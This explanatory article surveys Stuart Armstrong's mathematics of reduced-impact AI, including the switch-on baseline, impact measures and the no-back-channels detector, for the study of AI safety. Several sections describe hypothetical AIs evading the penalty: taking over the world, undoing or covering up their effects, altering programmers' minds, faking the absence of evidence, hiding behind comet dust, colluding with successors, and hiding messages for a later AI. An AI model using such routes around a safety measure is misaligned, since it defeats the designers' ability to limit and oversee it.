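# Stuart Armstrong's mathematics of reduced-impact AI and the no-back-channels construction

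## The goal of reduced impact and the world without the AI

Reduced-impact AI, or low-impact AI, is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that reaches its goal while changing the rest of the world as little as possible. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to define the idea mathematically in three posts published in 2012 and 2013 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. His definition compares the future in which the AI runs with one in which a chance event stops it from ever starting. The AI's score drops more the more these futures differ.

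A harmless goal can become dangerous when a powerful enough system pursues it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. A weak one improves a factory, but a very powerful one can make far more paperclips by seizing the Earth's resources and then sending missions to other planets, and nothing in the goal rules that out. Similarly, an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy a patient's cancer cells by killing her.

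Armstrong wanted a way to make AI safe without listing every harm it must avoid. Designers might start such a list with "don't kill anyone", then notice that the AI could instead imprison people, make them unhappy, or erode their sense of liberty. The list has to grow as the AI gains power and new ways to do harm. Some researchers hope to write out the safety conditions in full, and others hope that an AI can learn them from human feedback. Armstrong proposed limiting the AI's overall impact. If the AI barely changes anything, its goal can be crude or even wrong, and people have time to correct their mistakes.

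Armstrong observed that someone playing chess against IBM's Deep Blue can foresee few of the moves but knows how the game will end. Similarly, someone who knows that a superintelligent AI's goal is to make paperclips can't foresee its plans but knows that the future will contain a great many paperclips. The AI's motivation is then the most important fact about the world, and the name of the next US president hardly matters. Conversely, Armstrong reasoned, if an AI has reduced impact, knowing its motivation should not be particularly important, and the world should look much as it would if the AI had never existed.

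The second half of that intuition matters more. If every powerful AI would strip the Earth for raw materials whatever its goal, learning a particular AI's goal would add little to a forecast of the Earth's fate, even though the impact would be total. Comparing the world with the AI to the world without it reveals this impact, and Armstrong built his mathematics on that comparison.

GreaterWrong (2012), a site that mirrors LessWrong, dates the first post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, to 16 February 2012. In it Armstrong introduced the chance event, proposed several ways to measure the difference between the two futures, and asked readers for help with the mathematics. In February 2013 he published *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, whose title borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for the idea, "domesticity". That post applied one of these measures to a deliberately unrealistic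 example, in which an explosion would destroy any paperclips the AI had made. The third post, *Reduced impact AI*, which GreaterWrong (2013) dates to 11 November 2013, dropped the physical containment. It added a hypothetical detector that searches the future for traces of the AI, and an output channel through which the AI may act without penalty. The paper with Benjamin Levinstein put the measures into one framework and added ways of getting useful work out of such an AI. It is dated 2015, but Armstrong did not announce it on the Alignment Forum until May 2017, in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), and it is called the "2017 paper" below.

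### The objective

All the versions share one form. The AI picks the action with the highest expected value of

U − λR

where U scores the goal, R is the impact penalty, and λ is the penalty weight, which sets how much a unit of impact costs in units of the goal. (The 2017 paper writes u for the goal and μ for the weight.) R is zero when the future with the AI matches the future without it, and it rises as they diverge.

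U needs a ceiling, because otherwise a large enough gain in U can outweigh any penalty. Suppose U counts paperclips without limit. A modest plan yields 1,000 paperclips at R = 0.01, while a takeover yields 10²⁰ paperclips at R = 2. The takeover scores worse than the modest plan only if λ exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁹. But the modest plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 100,000, so no value of λ makes the modest plan the best option. Armstrong's 2012 example therefore used a paperclip maker whose score rises up to a thousand paperclips and then stays flat, and in November 2013 he required U to lie between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Levinstein add that performance close to the ceiling should not be too hard to reach, and they put no ceiling on R.

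A bounded goal does not make the AI safe by itself. An AI that has made its thousand paperclips can still raise its expected score a little by becoming more certain that there are a thousand, and it could use a planet's resources to guard and recount them. The bound keeps the gain from doing this small, so the penalty may outweigh it.

### The switch-on event

The impact penalty R compares the world with the AI to a baseline, but "the world in which the AI did not exist" is too vague a baseline to calculate with. It could mean that the engineers gave up a week earlier, that nobody founded the laboratory, or that the laws of physics make such machines impossible. Each alters a different stretch of history and leads to a different future.

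Armstrong makes the world without the AI a real possibility by having the AI start only if a physical event X occurs, where X has some chance of failing. The baseline is the world given ¬X. Until X occurs or fails, the two worlds share the same history, including the laboratory, staff and hardware. They then differ in one small physical fact, and an AI that can reason about physics can forecast what follows from either outcome. The comparison requires only ordinary conditional probability, the probability of some future given X and its probability given ¬X, and no theory of counterfactuals.

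In the 2012 version, a master AI gets a single action, which is to write the source code of a second AI, the disciple. If the event X happens, the code arrives intact through a wire and the disciple makes paperclips in an open factory; if not, nothing arrives. Before sending any code, the master forecasts the future for both outcomes and penalizes the code according to how much the forecasts differ. The master chooses the code before the event, so it is uncertain whether X will happen. But the master exists in both worlds, so the comparison leaves out any effect its existence has on history.

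The February 2013 version gave X even odds. This simplifies working out later whether the AI ran, because evidence that is ten times more likely under X than under ¬X then gives odds of exactly ten to one in favor of X. The comparison between X and ¬X does not depend on these initial odds, since a probability conditional on ¬X is the same whether ¬X is common or rare. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore prefer X to be almost certain. Designers who have built an AI presumably want to use it, and a tiny chance of failure is enough to define the baseline. They suggest sending a signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it.

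By November 2013 Armstrong had dropped the master and disciple, and X was the event that switched on the AI itself, perhaps by way of an electron travelling down a wire. The comparison now covers the AI's whole existence, but a running AI has excellent evidence that X happened. If it reasoned from that evidence, it would give ¬X zero probability. So Armstrong has it reason from B, the background knowledge about the world before the event, and forbids it to argue from its own existence. It must treat "X and B" and "¬X and B" as two physical situations, each with its own consequences.

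The source of the randomness matters too. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) showed how to adjust an AI's goal so that it would be indifferent to how a chance event turned out, such as whether explosives went off under it. He preferred a quantum measurement to a coin toss or any other event that is random only because people don't know its causes. The probability of a quantum event stays fixed, and the AI cannot predict the result in advance, which could lead to division by a probability of zero. Both reasons apply to reduced impact, where a baseline with zero probability would leave R undefined. A quantum event also gives no information about the past. If ¬X instead depended on a wire that failed because the laboratory was on fire, the baseline would be a world with a burning laboratory rather than a normal one.

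The AI's internal symbol for X must refer to that electron in that wire, or the AI will compare the wrong pair of futures. A commenter on the November post raised this danger, and Armstrong agreed that the symbols must be "properly grounded, or else the whole method fails". He considers this easier than defining human values because it involves physics and position rather than moral philosophy. A commenter on the 2012 post warned that somebody who knows how X turned out, or can persuade the AI that they might know, could blackmail it. Presumably they would threaten to do something drastic only if X had happened, which would make the two futures differ more and raise the penalty.

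Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that if the signal gets lost, the engineers will probably doubt their estimate of the odds and try again. The "world without the AI" then contains the AI, started a few minutes late. If the late AI would take over the world, a takeover by the AI started on time hardly changes the future, and the penalty for it shrinks towards zero. Armstrong and Levinstein point to methods that might make the AI disregard later attempts to start it, but they do not work them out.

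### Choosing the weight

Even with a sound baseline, somebody has to pick λ. In an example with invented numbers, the AI has three plans: do nothing (U = 0, R = 0), make a few paperclips (U = 0.99, R = 0.01), or take over the world to be more certain of making them (U = 0.9999, R = 2).

| Plan | Score at λ = 0.001 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | **0** | **0** |
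| A few paperclips | 0.98999 | 0.98 | −1.01 |
| Takeover | 0.9979 | −1.0001 | −399.0001 |

The AI takes over at λ = 0.001, makes a few paperclips at λ = 1, and does nothing at λ = 200. The paperclip plan scores higher than the takeover when λ is above about 0.005, and higher than inaction when λ is below 99. This range is wide enough that a designer whose guess was off from λ = 1 by a factor of fifty in either direction would still get the intended behaviour.

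This reassuring result depends on R = 0.01, which assumes that hardly anyone notices the paperclips. Suppose instead that the press reports that an AI has done something useful, and other people rush to build their own. The future now differs greatly from the one in which the AI stayed off, so the paperclip plan has R = 2, the same as the takeover. Both plans then incur the same penalty, but the paperclip plan has a slightly lower U, so the takeover scores higher at every λ. The AI does nothing if λ is above roughly 0.5 and takes over if λ is below that.

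Armstrong recognised from the start that a successful reduced-impact AI would have long-term social effects. In 2012 he set these aside, though he admitted that it was not clear how to do so. He suggested, among other things, committing to a million separate experiments so that no single run would matter much to history. In November 2013 he put the AI in a private room so that outsiders could not simply see whether it had come on. He also wrote that most values of λ would produce either an ordinary maximiser or "a complicated way of doing nothing", and that the behaviour in between was unclear.

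The 2017 paper uses this worry to argue against the natural procedure of starting with an enormous weight and lowering it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the weight to a dial. The designers might turn it down through a million steps at which the AI does nothing, then skip the safe region and land in the dangerous one on the next step, because they don't know how wide the safe region is. When the AI's success is bound to attract attention, there may be no safe region at all. This is the case with the invented numbers once the paperclips become news, since the AI does nothing until λ falls below one half and then takes over the world.

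A commenter on the November post added that the AI might exploit the procedure. If it expects the designers to keep lowering λ, it has a reason to do nothing so that a later version can run under a lower weight. Armstrong replied that he had ways to block such cooperation between an AI and its successors. Without them, the penalty would probably not help, because designers who cannot see into the room would see nothing happen after either X or ¬X and would lower λ in both worlds. R would therefore measure no difference.

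Armstrong's November 2013 design therefore exempts one output channel from the penalty, rather than relying on tuning λ to get useful work from the AI. The AI can then help, and be seen to help, through that channel without being penalized.

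## Ways to measure the difference between two futures

Once the switch-on event has defined a world with the AI and a world without it, R needs a formula for how far apart their futures are. The obvious one takes every possible world w, finds how much its probability differs between X and ¬X, and adds up the results:

R = Σ |P(w|X) − P(w|¬X)|

Armstrong explained in *The mathematics of reduced impact* why this fails. A full description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it. A world with a running AI has practically zero probability given ¬X, and a world without one has practically zero probability given X. The two distributions don't overlap, so the sum is 2 (1 from each) whatever the AI does. Subtracting 2λ from every plan's score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AI behaves as if there were no penalty.

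Leaving the AI out of the description helps only briefly. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that X and ¬X put particles in different places, and that these differences compound over time. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but many other small events could have swung the election, so they don't want it to count as high impact. R should measure only the changes that someone could predict from knowing X.

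### Coarse graining

Armstrong's first remedy was to sort worlds into cells and compare the cells' probabilities. His principle was that "similar worlds should be similarly likely" whether or not anyone built the AI. To define similarity, the designers choose a huge number of measurements, such as each country's GDP, the sewage pumped through each city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Worlds with nearly the same values for every measurement share a cell. A cell can contain worlds both with and without the AI, so its probability can be the same given X and given ¬X.

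Nobody has to take these measurements, because they only define the cells and the AI estimates the probabilities. The definitions can be rough. Armstrong and Levinstein would let "the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange" mean the signal on one particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange doesn't exist and the wire carries noise. But designers must leave out anything too closely tied to X. The AI's electricity use is unsuitable, but the whole county's may be fine if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

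The AI has to estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. Suppose it expects that being switched on will change where a hurricane strikes, but it can't predict how, and 100 places are equally likely in both worlds. Each place has a 1% probability either way, so the hurricane adds nothing to R. If the AI instead estimated how much the two actual futures would differ, it would be about 99% sure that the hurricane struck a different place, and R would be large for every plan.

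Armstrong admitted that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing GDP, or while barely changing the reports of GDP that reach it. The cells might also group together worlds that people would find very different. He hoped that more measurements would close these gaps, especially since even a small rise in R might deter a takeover if U is bounded. One commenter was not reassured by the fact that nobody could name a loophole in millions of constraints, and guessed that someone three standard deviations more intelligent than the designers would have a 1% chance of finding one per attempt. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

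### Comparing shapes

Armstrong also considered having the AI compare only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their variance or number of peaks, instead of matching up worlds. Without a powerful AI, the future is uncertain and probability spreads over many outcomes. An AI that steers the world towards its goal concentrates probability on a few outcomes, so its influence shows up as a change in the distribution's shape.

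But very different futures can have the same shape. Suppose that without the AI there is a 70% chance of peace and a 30% chance of war, and that with it there is a 70% chance of a planet covered in steel paperclips and a 30% chance of one covered in brass paperclips. Both distributions contain 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Armstrong suggested reweighting the worlds in various ways and comparing the shapes again, which would make such a match harder to arrange. But Armstrong and Levinstein concede that they don't know whether an AI could match the shape while optimizing the world for its own goal.

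Information theory has a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Applied here, it is

D = Σ P(w|¬X) log [P(w|¬X) / P(w|X)]

Every exact world in which the AI stayed off has positive probability given ¬X and zero probability given X. The formula divides by zero, so D is infinite for every plan and can't rank them. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest trying bounded measures from the family of Bregman divergences, but leave open whether they would work. The simplest Bregman divergence adds up the squared differences in probability. When the distributions don't overlap, this sum depends only on how concentrated each distribution is, so it too compares their shapes and ignores what the worlds contain.

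In 2012 Armstrong also proposed comparing descriptions of the two futures. The AI's impact is low if a description of the future with the AI needs only a short addition to describe the future without it. But the shortest description of the future with the AI might be the AI's source code and the fact that X happened. That description is short even if the AI destroys everything, so Armstrong would have to rule it out.

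### How much X reveals

The third approach measures how informative X is compared with other facts. If an AI has low impact, learning that it ran should improve a forecast no more than learning many other facts would.

The hard part is measuring how important a fact is. Facts overlap, so Armstrong first considered compressing the evidence to remove the repetition, but after compression every bit seems equally important. The name of the next US president intuitively matters more than the species of a plant in Armstrong's garden, yet within eight minutes the plant's species affects the positions of atoms in the sun. The president matters more only to a forecaster who can't follow every atom and has to work with averages such as temperature and pressure. This approach therefore also depends on coarse graining, but here the coarse graining comes from the AI's own limitations.

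A variant compares the importance of other facts in the two worlds. Suppose some complicated pattern of lights and sounds can hack the human mind. In a normal year, this fact matters less than who wins the election, but it matters more if an AI plans to take over. Armstrong would penalize the AI for such reversals, so that a takeover could use only facts that were going to be important anyway, and only to the degree that they were.

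Armstrong and Levinstein later gave the third approach a formula. They take a large collection of test goals u′, chosen to include roughly everything people might care about, and a large collection of facts, and define

R = max |E(u′|F, X) − E(u′|F, ¬X)|

where E is the expected score and the maximum runs over the test goals and over sets of facts F. R is small if knowing X hardly changes the expected score of any test goal, whatever else one knows. They exclude goals that care directly about X.

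The result depends heavily on the choice of test goals. If they include every way of scoring the cells between 0 and 1, then for any fixed F the maximum is half the sum of the absolute differences between the cells' probabilities. The goal that reaches this maximum gives a score of 1 to each cell that X makes more likely and 0 to the rest. A narrower set of goals could leave out changes that nobody cares about, but somebody would first have to work out what people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could select the goals.

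### A box with a bomb

Armstrong thought the third approach was the most promising, and he tried to build an example of it in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. The AI makes its paperclips in a box, and a bomb goes off after one hour. The setup also includes a chaotic antimatter gas, so that the explosion scrambles what happened inside. R is again the summed difference in probability, but only for the future after the explosion.

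After the explosion, none of the later worlds needs to contain a running AI, so the two distributions can overlap, unlike in the direct comparison. If the AI stays in the box, a forecaster learns almost nothing about the later future from X, and R is close to zero. If it gets a copy of itself out, the futures diverge and R can approach 2. Armstrong was asking only whether the penalty would keep the AI in the box, and he wanted readers to find flaws in the logic before considering practicality.

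### Testing the 2017 formula

The 2017 paper, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still cites as an example of penalizing departures from a baseline, also has a formula for coarse graining:

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

V is a cell of worlds, and R is the largest change in the probability of any single cell. R can be tiny even when the AI changes the future completely. For example (this calculation is not in the paper), suppose there are a million cells. Without the AI, the future is equally likely to fall in any cell of the first half, and with the AI, in any cell of the second half. Each cell's probability changes by the same amount, so R is only 1/500,000.

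| Change in the future | Largest difference | Summed difference |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance becomes 51% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Spread over half the cells → spread over the other half | 0.000002 | 2 |
| Spread over half the cells → one cell in the other half | 1 | 2 |

The paper's formula gives nudging a coin toss 5,000 times the impact of moving the whole future into the other half. The formula works well against an AI that forces the world into one predictable cell. But its result, R, can never exceed the probability of the most likely cell in either future, so an AI can keep R low by leaving the measured details varied.

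Adding measurements makes this worse. Three hundred yes-or-no measurements define about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cells, and the same complete displacement then gives R = 10⁻⁹⁰, so λ would have to exceed 10⁸⁸ to outweigh a gain of 0.01 in U. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. The summed difference avoids this failure.

Both formulas have an upper limit, 1 for the maximum and 2 for the sum, although the paper states that R has none. Once an AI's penalty reaches that limit, the AI can do any amount of further damage without increasing it.

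### The butterfly effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected to the whole approach in the comments on the 2012 post. He argued that an AI with a huge penalty to minimize has a reason to exert a great deal of power. He predicted that it would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects, the large consequences that tiny disturbances can have in a chaotic system. This would force the world's measurements back to what they would have been without the AI.

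Paul Christiano shared Yudkowsky's pessimism but rejected this argument. The AI can always do nothing, in which case it loses at most 1, the maximum value of U. If massive nanotechnology reliably incurs a weighted penalty above 1, the AI will never choose it. The penalty R also depends on the AI's beliefs. Moving a few electrons may change the weather, but the AI can't tell how, so its forecast hardly changes.

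Yudkowsky answered with a story in which a researcher asks an AI whether a computer program will ever halt, reads "YES" and sneezes. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

Christiano replied that a hurricane depends on many uncertain events, and compared it to the parity of a long string of bits. Suppose a hurricane forms if an odd number of 1,001 bits are 1. The AI controls one bit and can guess each of the others with 99% accuracy. It should expect about ten wrong guesses among the thousand, and that number is almost equally likely to be odd or even. Each uncertain bit multiplies the effect of the AI's own bit by 0.98 (1 minus twice the chance of error), so switching the AI's bit changes the probability of a hurricane by 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. If the AI knew all the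 other bits, switching its own would change the probability from 0 to 1.

The commenter wedrifid objected that the sneeze really does prevent the hurricane, whatever anyone believes. That is true, but Christiano was right on this point because R contains only the AI's probabilities, so an AI has no reason to cancel a butterfly effect it can't foresee.

But wedrifid then gave an example without chaos. This time the program halts only if a certain theorem is true, so the answer proves the theorem. The proof leads to new physics, which leads to a new energy technology, which leads to one of several very different societies. The AI can foresee this upheaval, and also that refusing to answer would give the researchers information. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and added a smaller case, in which an answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner and the AI goes to great lengths to reunite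 them.

Christiano responded by limiting R to the world outside the box for the next hour. After half an hour, the operators destroy everything in the box except a register holding the answer. They read the register once the hour is over, so the consequences of the answer fall outside R. Yudkowsky asked whether this was any different from an AI that cares only about the next hour, has a short output, and gets blown up afterwards. Christiano called it a formal version of "stay in the box". He agreed that the answer itself could be malicious, and doubted that Armstrong's more general notion was possible.

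Foreseeable effects therefore remain a problem, and the option of doing nothing doesn't always solve it. Suppose that answering gives U = 1 and R = 0.5, while answering and then using vast power to undo the consequences gives U = 1 and R = 0.01. The second plan beats the first at every λ, and it beats doing nothing when λ is below 100. If the measurements also detect the use of vast power, so that R = 1.5, the AI never chooses the second plan. Whether Yudkowsky's objection holds depends on whether the AI can use that much power without changing the measurements.

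Armstrong proposed choosing measurements that are too chaotic for the AI to predict how small disturbances would affect them, but predictable enough to register large ones. The Dow Jones average might be a poor choice, because an AI could foresee that its own success would help a company about to go public. Market volatility might be better. He called finding such measurements "a tall order" and worried that there might not be enough of them. If the AI could predict the effects of small disturbances anyway, it would foresee a large R for every action and do nothing. The scheme therefore has the drawback that improving the AI's forecasting reduces what it can do.

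### Chaos, stasis and cover-ups

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2016 and argued that if R counts actual changes, chaos weakens its restraint on the AI. Every action rearranges the whole atmosphere anyway, so R gives the AI little reason not to send a hurricane where it wants one. Armstrong's approach of counting only foreseeable changes fixes this, because a hurricane that the AI aims is foreseeable. But Yudkowsky asked whether the AI could then release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Measuring total deaths helps if the poison kills millions. If it kills a thousand people at random, no individual's risk changes much, and neither does the forecast of total deaths worldwide, which are around 60 million a year. R could therefore miss these deaths in the same way that it ignores harmless side effects.

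Yudkowsky's other concern was stasis. The AI might install a weather-control system so that its later actions wouldn't disturb the weather, or spread across galaxies to keep everything in its expected state. This is less of a threat when R compares forecasts. If a hurricane was equally likely to strike any of 100 places and the AI steers it to one of them, the summed difference is 1.98, almost the maximum. To keep R low, the AI would have to preserve the uncertainty as well. But Yudkowsky also imagined the AI altering its programmers' minds so that they acted as they would have if it had done nothing. People's reactions to a useful result are often foreseeable, and suppressing them could bring the two forecasts closer together.

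In 2013 Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, raised the possibility that an AI could do something drastic and then remove the evidence. A penalty based only on the later future would not count the drastic act if the AI restored the world well enough. As a safeguard, Armstrong had suggested in the 2012 discussion that the penalty use the largest difference between the worlds at any moment. An AI that seized the world and later put everything back would still be penalized for the seizure, if the measurements registered it at the time.

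## The no-back-channels design and its loopholes

Armstrong illustrated the November 2013 design with a scenario in which a comet is heading for Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it, but they lack the data to aim it, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI has the crude goal "save all humans", is not seriously confined, and can move about and use tools. Armstrong wanted it to supply the coordinates and then shut itself down, without doing anything else.

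### A detector fifty years away

Earlier measures tried to add up what the AI had changed. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong instead considered whether anybody could later tell that the AI had existed. If a thorough search of the Earth and the solar system in 50 years finds no evidence for or against the existence of Mr Y, then Mr Y had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein caution that this test can fail if the description is too specific. Nobody can tell today whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper with exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but the killer still had an impact. The switch-on event X avoids this problem because the search only has to decide between X and ¬X.

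The private room hides whether the AI was turned on. After an hour, the designers overwrite the AI's mind and shake the room vigorously. The room is meant to give the AI a chance to leave no sign that it ever ran, not to contain it.

The future slice consists of every point 50 years after the start, thickened to about a metre. Any influence the present has on what happens after the slice must pass through it. S is the position and velocity of every particle in the slice, with some noise. Armstrong assumes deterministic physics, so without the noise an ideal reasoner could recover the whole past from S, including whether X happened.

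Human investigators might miss the traces, and after a takeover there might be no humans left to look. The detector P is therefore hypothetical, an idealised version of the AI's own probability module with almost unlimited memory and time. The AI has only the bounded estimator P'. It can't see S, which lies in the future, or compute what P would conclude. But it can make sensible estimates about P, such as how much better P would do at a particular task.

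The detector works out how much more probable the data are if the AI ran than if it didn't. The penalty is the AI's own estimate of that ratio, made before it acts:

R = E'[P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B)]

Here B is again the background knowledge, and E' is the expected value according to P'. A ratio of 1 means that S contains no evidence either way.

Suppose S would contain a certain trace with probability 0.01 if the AI never ran. A quiet plan raises this probability to 0.011, and an expansive plan raises it to 0.99. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not Armstrong's.

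| Plan | Chance of a trace | Ratio with the trace | Ratio without it | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.011 | 1.1 | 0.999 | 1.0001 |
| Expansive | 0.99 | 99 | 0.0101 | 98.01 |

U can't exceed 1, so any λ above about 0.01 makes the quiet plan score higher than the expansive one. The expected ratio also has no upper limit, unlike the summed difference in probability. If a trace would appear by chance in one world in a billion and a plan makes it certain, R is a billion.

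The comet example shows why this isn't enough. A living Earth in 50 years would be overwhelming evidence that the AI had run, so an AI with a substantial λ would let the comet hit.

### The output channel

Armstrong therefore exempts the output O, which is the message the AI sends along a particular wire (here, the coordinates). He gives the detector O before it examines S, so the ratio becomes P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,O,B). Given that the right coordinates reached the laser, the Earth's survival is no further evidence of whether the AI ran.

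But the denominator now describes a world in which the AI never ran and its message arrived anyway. To make this possible, Armstrong connects the wire to a noisy gas if X fails, so that random fluctuations type out a message. The gas will almost certainly type gibberish, but the comparison only requires that it could type the right coordinates by chance. In both worlds the laser destroys the comet, and people conclude that an AI saved them and rush to build more. This publicity, which could otherwise leave λ with no safe value, therefore no longer adds to the penalty.

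Daniel Dewey, who had written about AIs that learn what to value, found a gap in this. If a coherent message appears even though X failed, it is far more likely that the AI came on in some other way, perhaps because of a passing cosmic ray, than that the gas produced the message by chance. The gas would produce a given 100-byte message about once in 10²⁴¹ attempts, so even if the odds of an accidental start were one in 10¹⁰⁰, the accident would be the better explanation by a factor of 10¹⁴¹. The baseline would then contain the AI, as it does when engineers retry a failed start, and a takeover would incur almost no penalty.

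Armstrong therefore replaced O in the denominator with Õ, which stands for the same message together with the fact that the gas produced it. The AI takes the action a with the highest value of

E'(U|a) − λE'[P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B) | a]

where S, O and Õ all depend on a. The AI may change the future as much as it likes through the content of its message. Any other change costs it something if a detector that has read the message could use the change to tell the AI from a lucky gas. If the AI sends the coordinates and also slips a copy of itself out of the room, the gas world has nothing to match the copy, and the ratio soars. Armstrong accordingly described the result as an AI with no back channels rather than a reduced-impact AI proper.

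If filming the AI were safe, which Armstrong stressed it isn't, designers could add the camera feed to the channel O, and whatever people learned from watching would go unpenalised. They could also reduce the penalty for effects through O. The AI can do some work without any channel. If a constant stream of paperclips already flows through the room and nobody keeps careful records, the AI can add a few without leaving evidence that would last 50 years.

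### What the ratio rewards

When the detector correctly expects what the AI will do, the penalty R is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the futures given X and given ¬X. Let p be the probability of each possible S given X, and q its probability given ¬X. A running AI expects each S with probability p, and the ratio there is p/q, so the expected ratio R is Σp²/q. The chi-squared divergence is Σ(p − q)²/q, which equals Σp²/q − 1, an identity that *Estimation of discrete distributions with high probability under χ²-divergence* (2025) also uses. R reaches its minimum of 1 only when the two futures have the same distribution. Small values are also meaningful. *Statistical and Computational Phase Transitions in Group Testing* (2022) notes that standard arguments use this divergence to show that detection is impossible.

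R measures detectability, though, which can differ from harm. A plan with a 1% chance of leaving a harmless mark that would arise by chance in one world in a billion has an R of about 100,000. Anything that happens in the room and leaves no trace doesn't increase R. One commenter pointed out that the AI could simulate humans without restriction.

A worse problem appears if the detector's expectation is wrong. The action determines what S will contain, but P(S|X,B) depends on what the detector expects from an AI that has come on. Suppose the detector expects the expansive plan and gives the trace a probability of 0.99 under X. An AI that leaves the trace at its natural rate of 1% gets an expected ratio of exactly 1, but an AI that eliminates the trace gets 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. It gains almost a full λ by leaving less sign of an AI than there would be in a world without one. Taylor et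 al. (2016) worried that an AI with an impact penalty might similarly use every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it.

A detector that knew the AI's source code might predict its action correctly, which would remove this incentive, but the formula doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Taking the logarithm of the ratio wouldn't help either. *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2026) shows that the logarithm's average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence when the expectation is right. When the expectation is wrong, the logarithm can fall without limit, while the ratio can't go below zero.

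The 2017 paper has two versions that treat evidence for and against the AI alike. One replaces the ratio with the expected absolute difference between P(S|X,B) and P(S|¬X,B). In the example with the mistaken detector, this difference is 0.98 whether the trace appears or not, so the AI gains nothing by faking the trace's absence, but it also gains nothing by restraint. This version also shares the flaw of the largest-difference formula for coarse graining, because each exact S has a tiny probability in either world.

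The other version, equation 3 in the paper, is for a detector that can always tell whether the AI ran. The detector receives a random sample of S, and R is the smallest share of the data at which either the expected ratio or the expected inverse ratio exceeds 10. Including the inverse ratio makes faked absence count as detectable. But if the detector wrongly expects the expansive plan, an AI that leaves the trace at its natural rate gets an expected inverse ratio of 98, so honest restraint counts as detectable too. The two-sided versions remove the reward for faking, but they still need a detector with the right expectations.

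Equation 3 also has the wrong sign for a penalty. If the detector can spot a takeover from 0.1% of the data, the takeover has R = 0.001. A quiet plan that takes 90% of the data to detect has R = 0.9. Subtracting λR penalizes the quiet plan 900 times as much as the takeover. Subtracting λ(1 − R) would fix this, with R set to 1 when all of S isn't enough to detect the plan.

Armstrong (2014) first described the idea in *Reduced impact in practice*, as a test he had developed with Yudkowsky. The test compares a paperclip-making AI with a harmless computer that calculates digits of e in a similar shielded room. A superintelligence samples random data 50 years later, and the AI passes if the superintelligence needs as much evidence to reach 90 to 1 odds about whether the AI ran as it needs for the computer. Armstrong saw that the AI could cheat by filling the universe with paperclips and news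 of whether the computer had run, which would make both equally easy to detect. He suggested counting only evidence about the computer that was not also evidence about the AI.

### Loopholes and replies

Armstrong conceded that the AI could do harm through O, and said that his method makes the output channel "the only unsafe part of the system". One commenter imagined the AI aiming the laser so that a smaller comet took a new course and destroyed a city. Armstrong replied that an AI trying to save all humans would gain nothing by this. Another commenter said they had met people who could argue lucidly that nuking a city would benefit humanity overall. Designers have to control the output channel in other ways, such as by accepting only coordinates. A commenter proposed a single-bit channel, but noted that the AI's influence would add up over many uses.

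The AI might also run amok for 49 years and spend the 50th putting everything back. Armstrong answered that it would have to recreate 49 years of art and engineering, and make new people with false memories. Light that left in the first year would also be about 49 light years away when it crossed the slice, and nothing could overtake it. The AI could surround the solar system with mirrors, but then it would have to hide them. To make a reset harder, Armstrong suggested using less noise in the data from far away.

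That is a strong reply to a plain reset, but the commenter then combined the reset with the output channel. The AI could choose coordinates that shatter the comet into a cloud of dust around the Earth, then do what it liked behind the cloud. The dust follows from O, so the AI would not be penalized for it. Armstrong called this interesting and said he would have to think about it. He also liked the idea of a thicker slice, covering years 50 to 60, which would make it harder for the AI to time its activity to miss the inspection.

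The noise level must be low enough for a takeover to be detected, but high enough that the ratio is close to 1 for at least some plans. Armstrong thought a wide range of levels would work, because an hour's activity in a room is very hard to detect after 50 years, while humans would have recorded a takeover and broadcast messages about it. He expected the AI to do nothing if there was too little noise, but this doesn't quite follow. Even an idle computer gives off heat and radiation, so an AI facing a very sensitive detector might do better by going out to erase those traces than by sitting still.

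Another commenter suggested that the AI could hide a message for a much later AI. Armstrong replied that this requires a dangerous later AI, which would be very bad anyway. His reply doesn't address the possibility that the message itself makes the later AI dangerous. No cipher would reliably fool a detector with almost unlimited computing power, but the noise could help hide a message. The noise blurs only the detector's data, so a message written in detail too fine for the detector to make out could cross the slice and still be readable on the other side. Armstrong saw no difficulty if a second AI is independent of the first, and if people build it because the first one worked, they must have learned of that success only through O.

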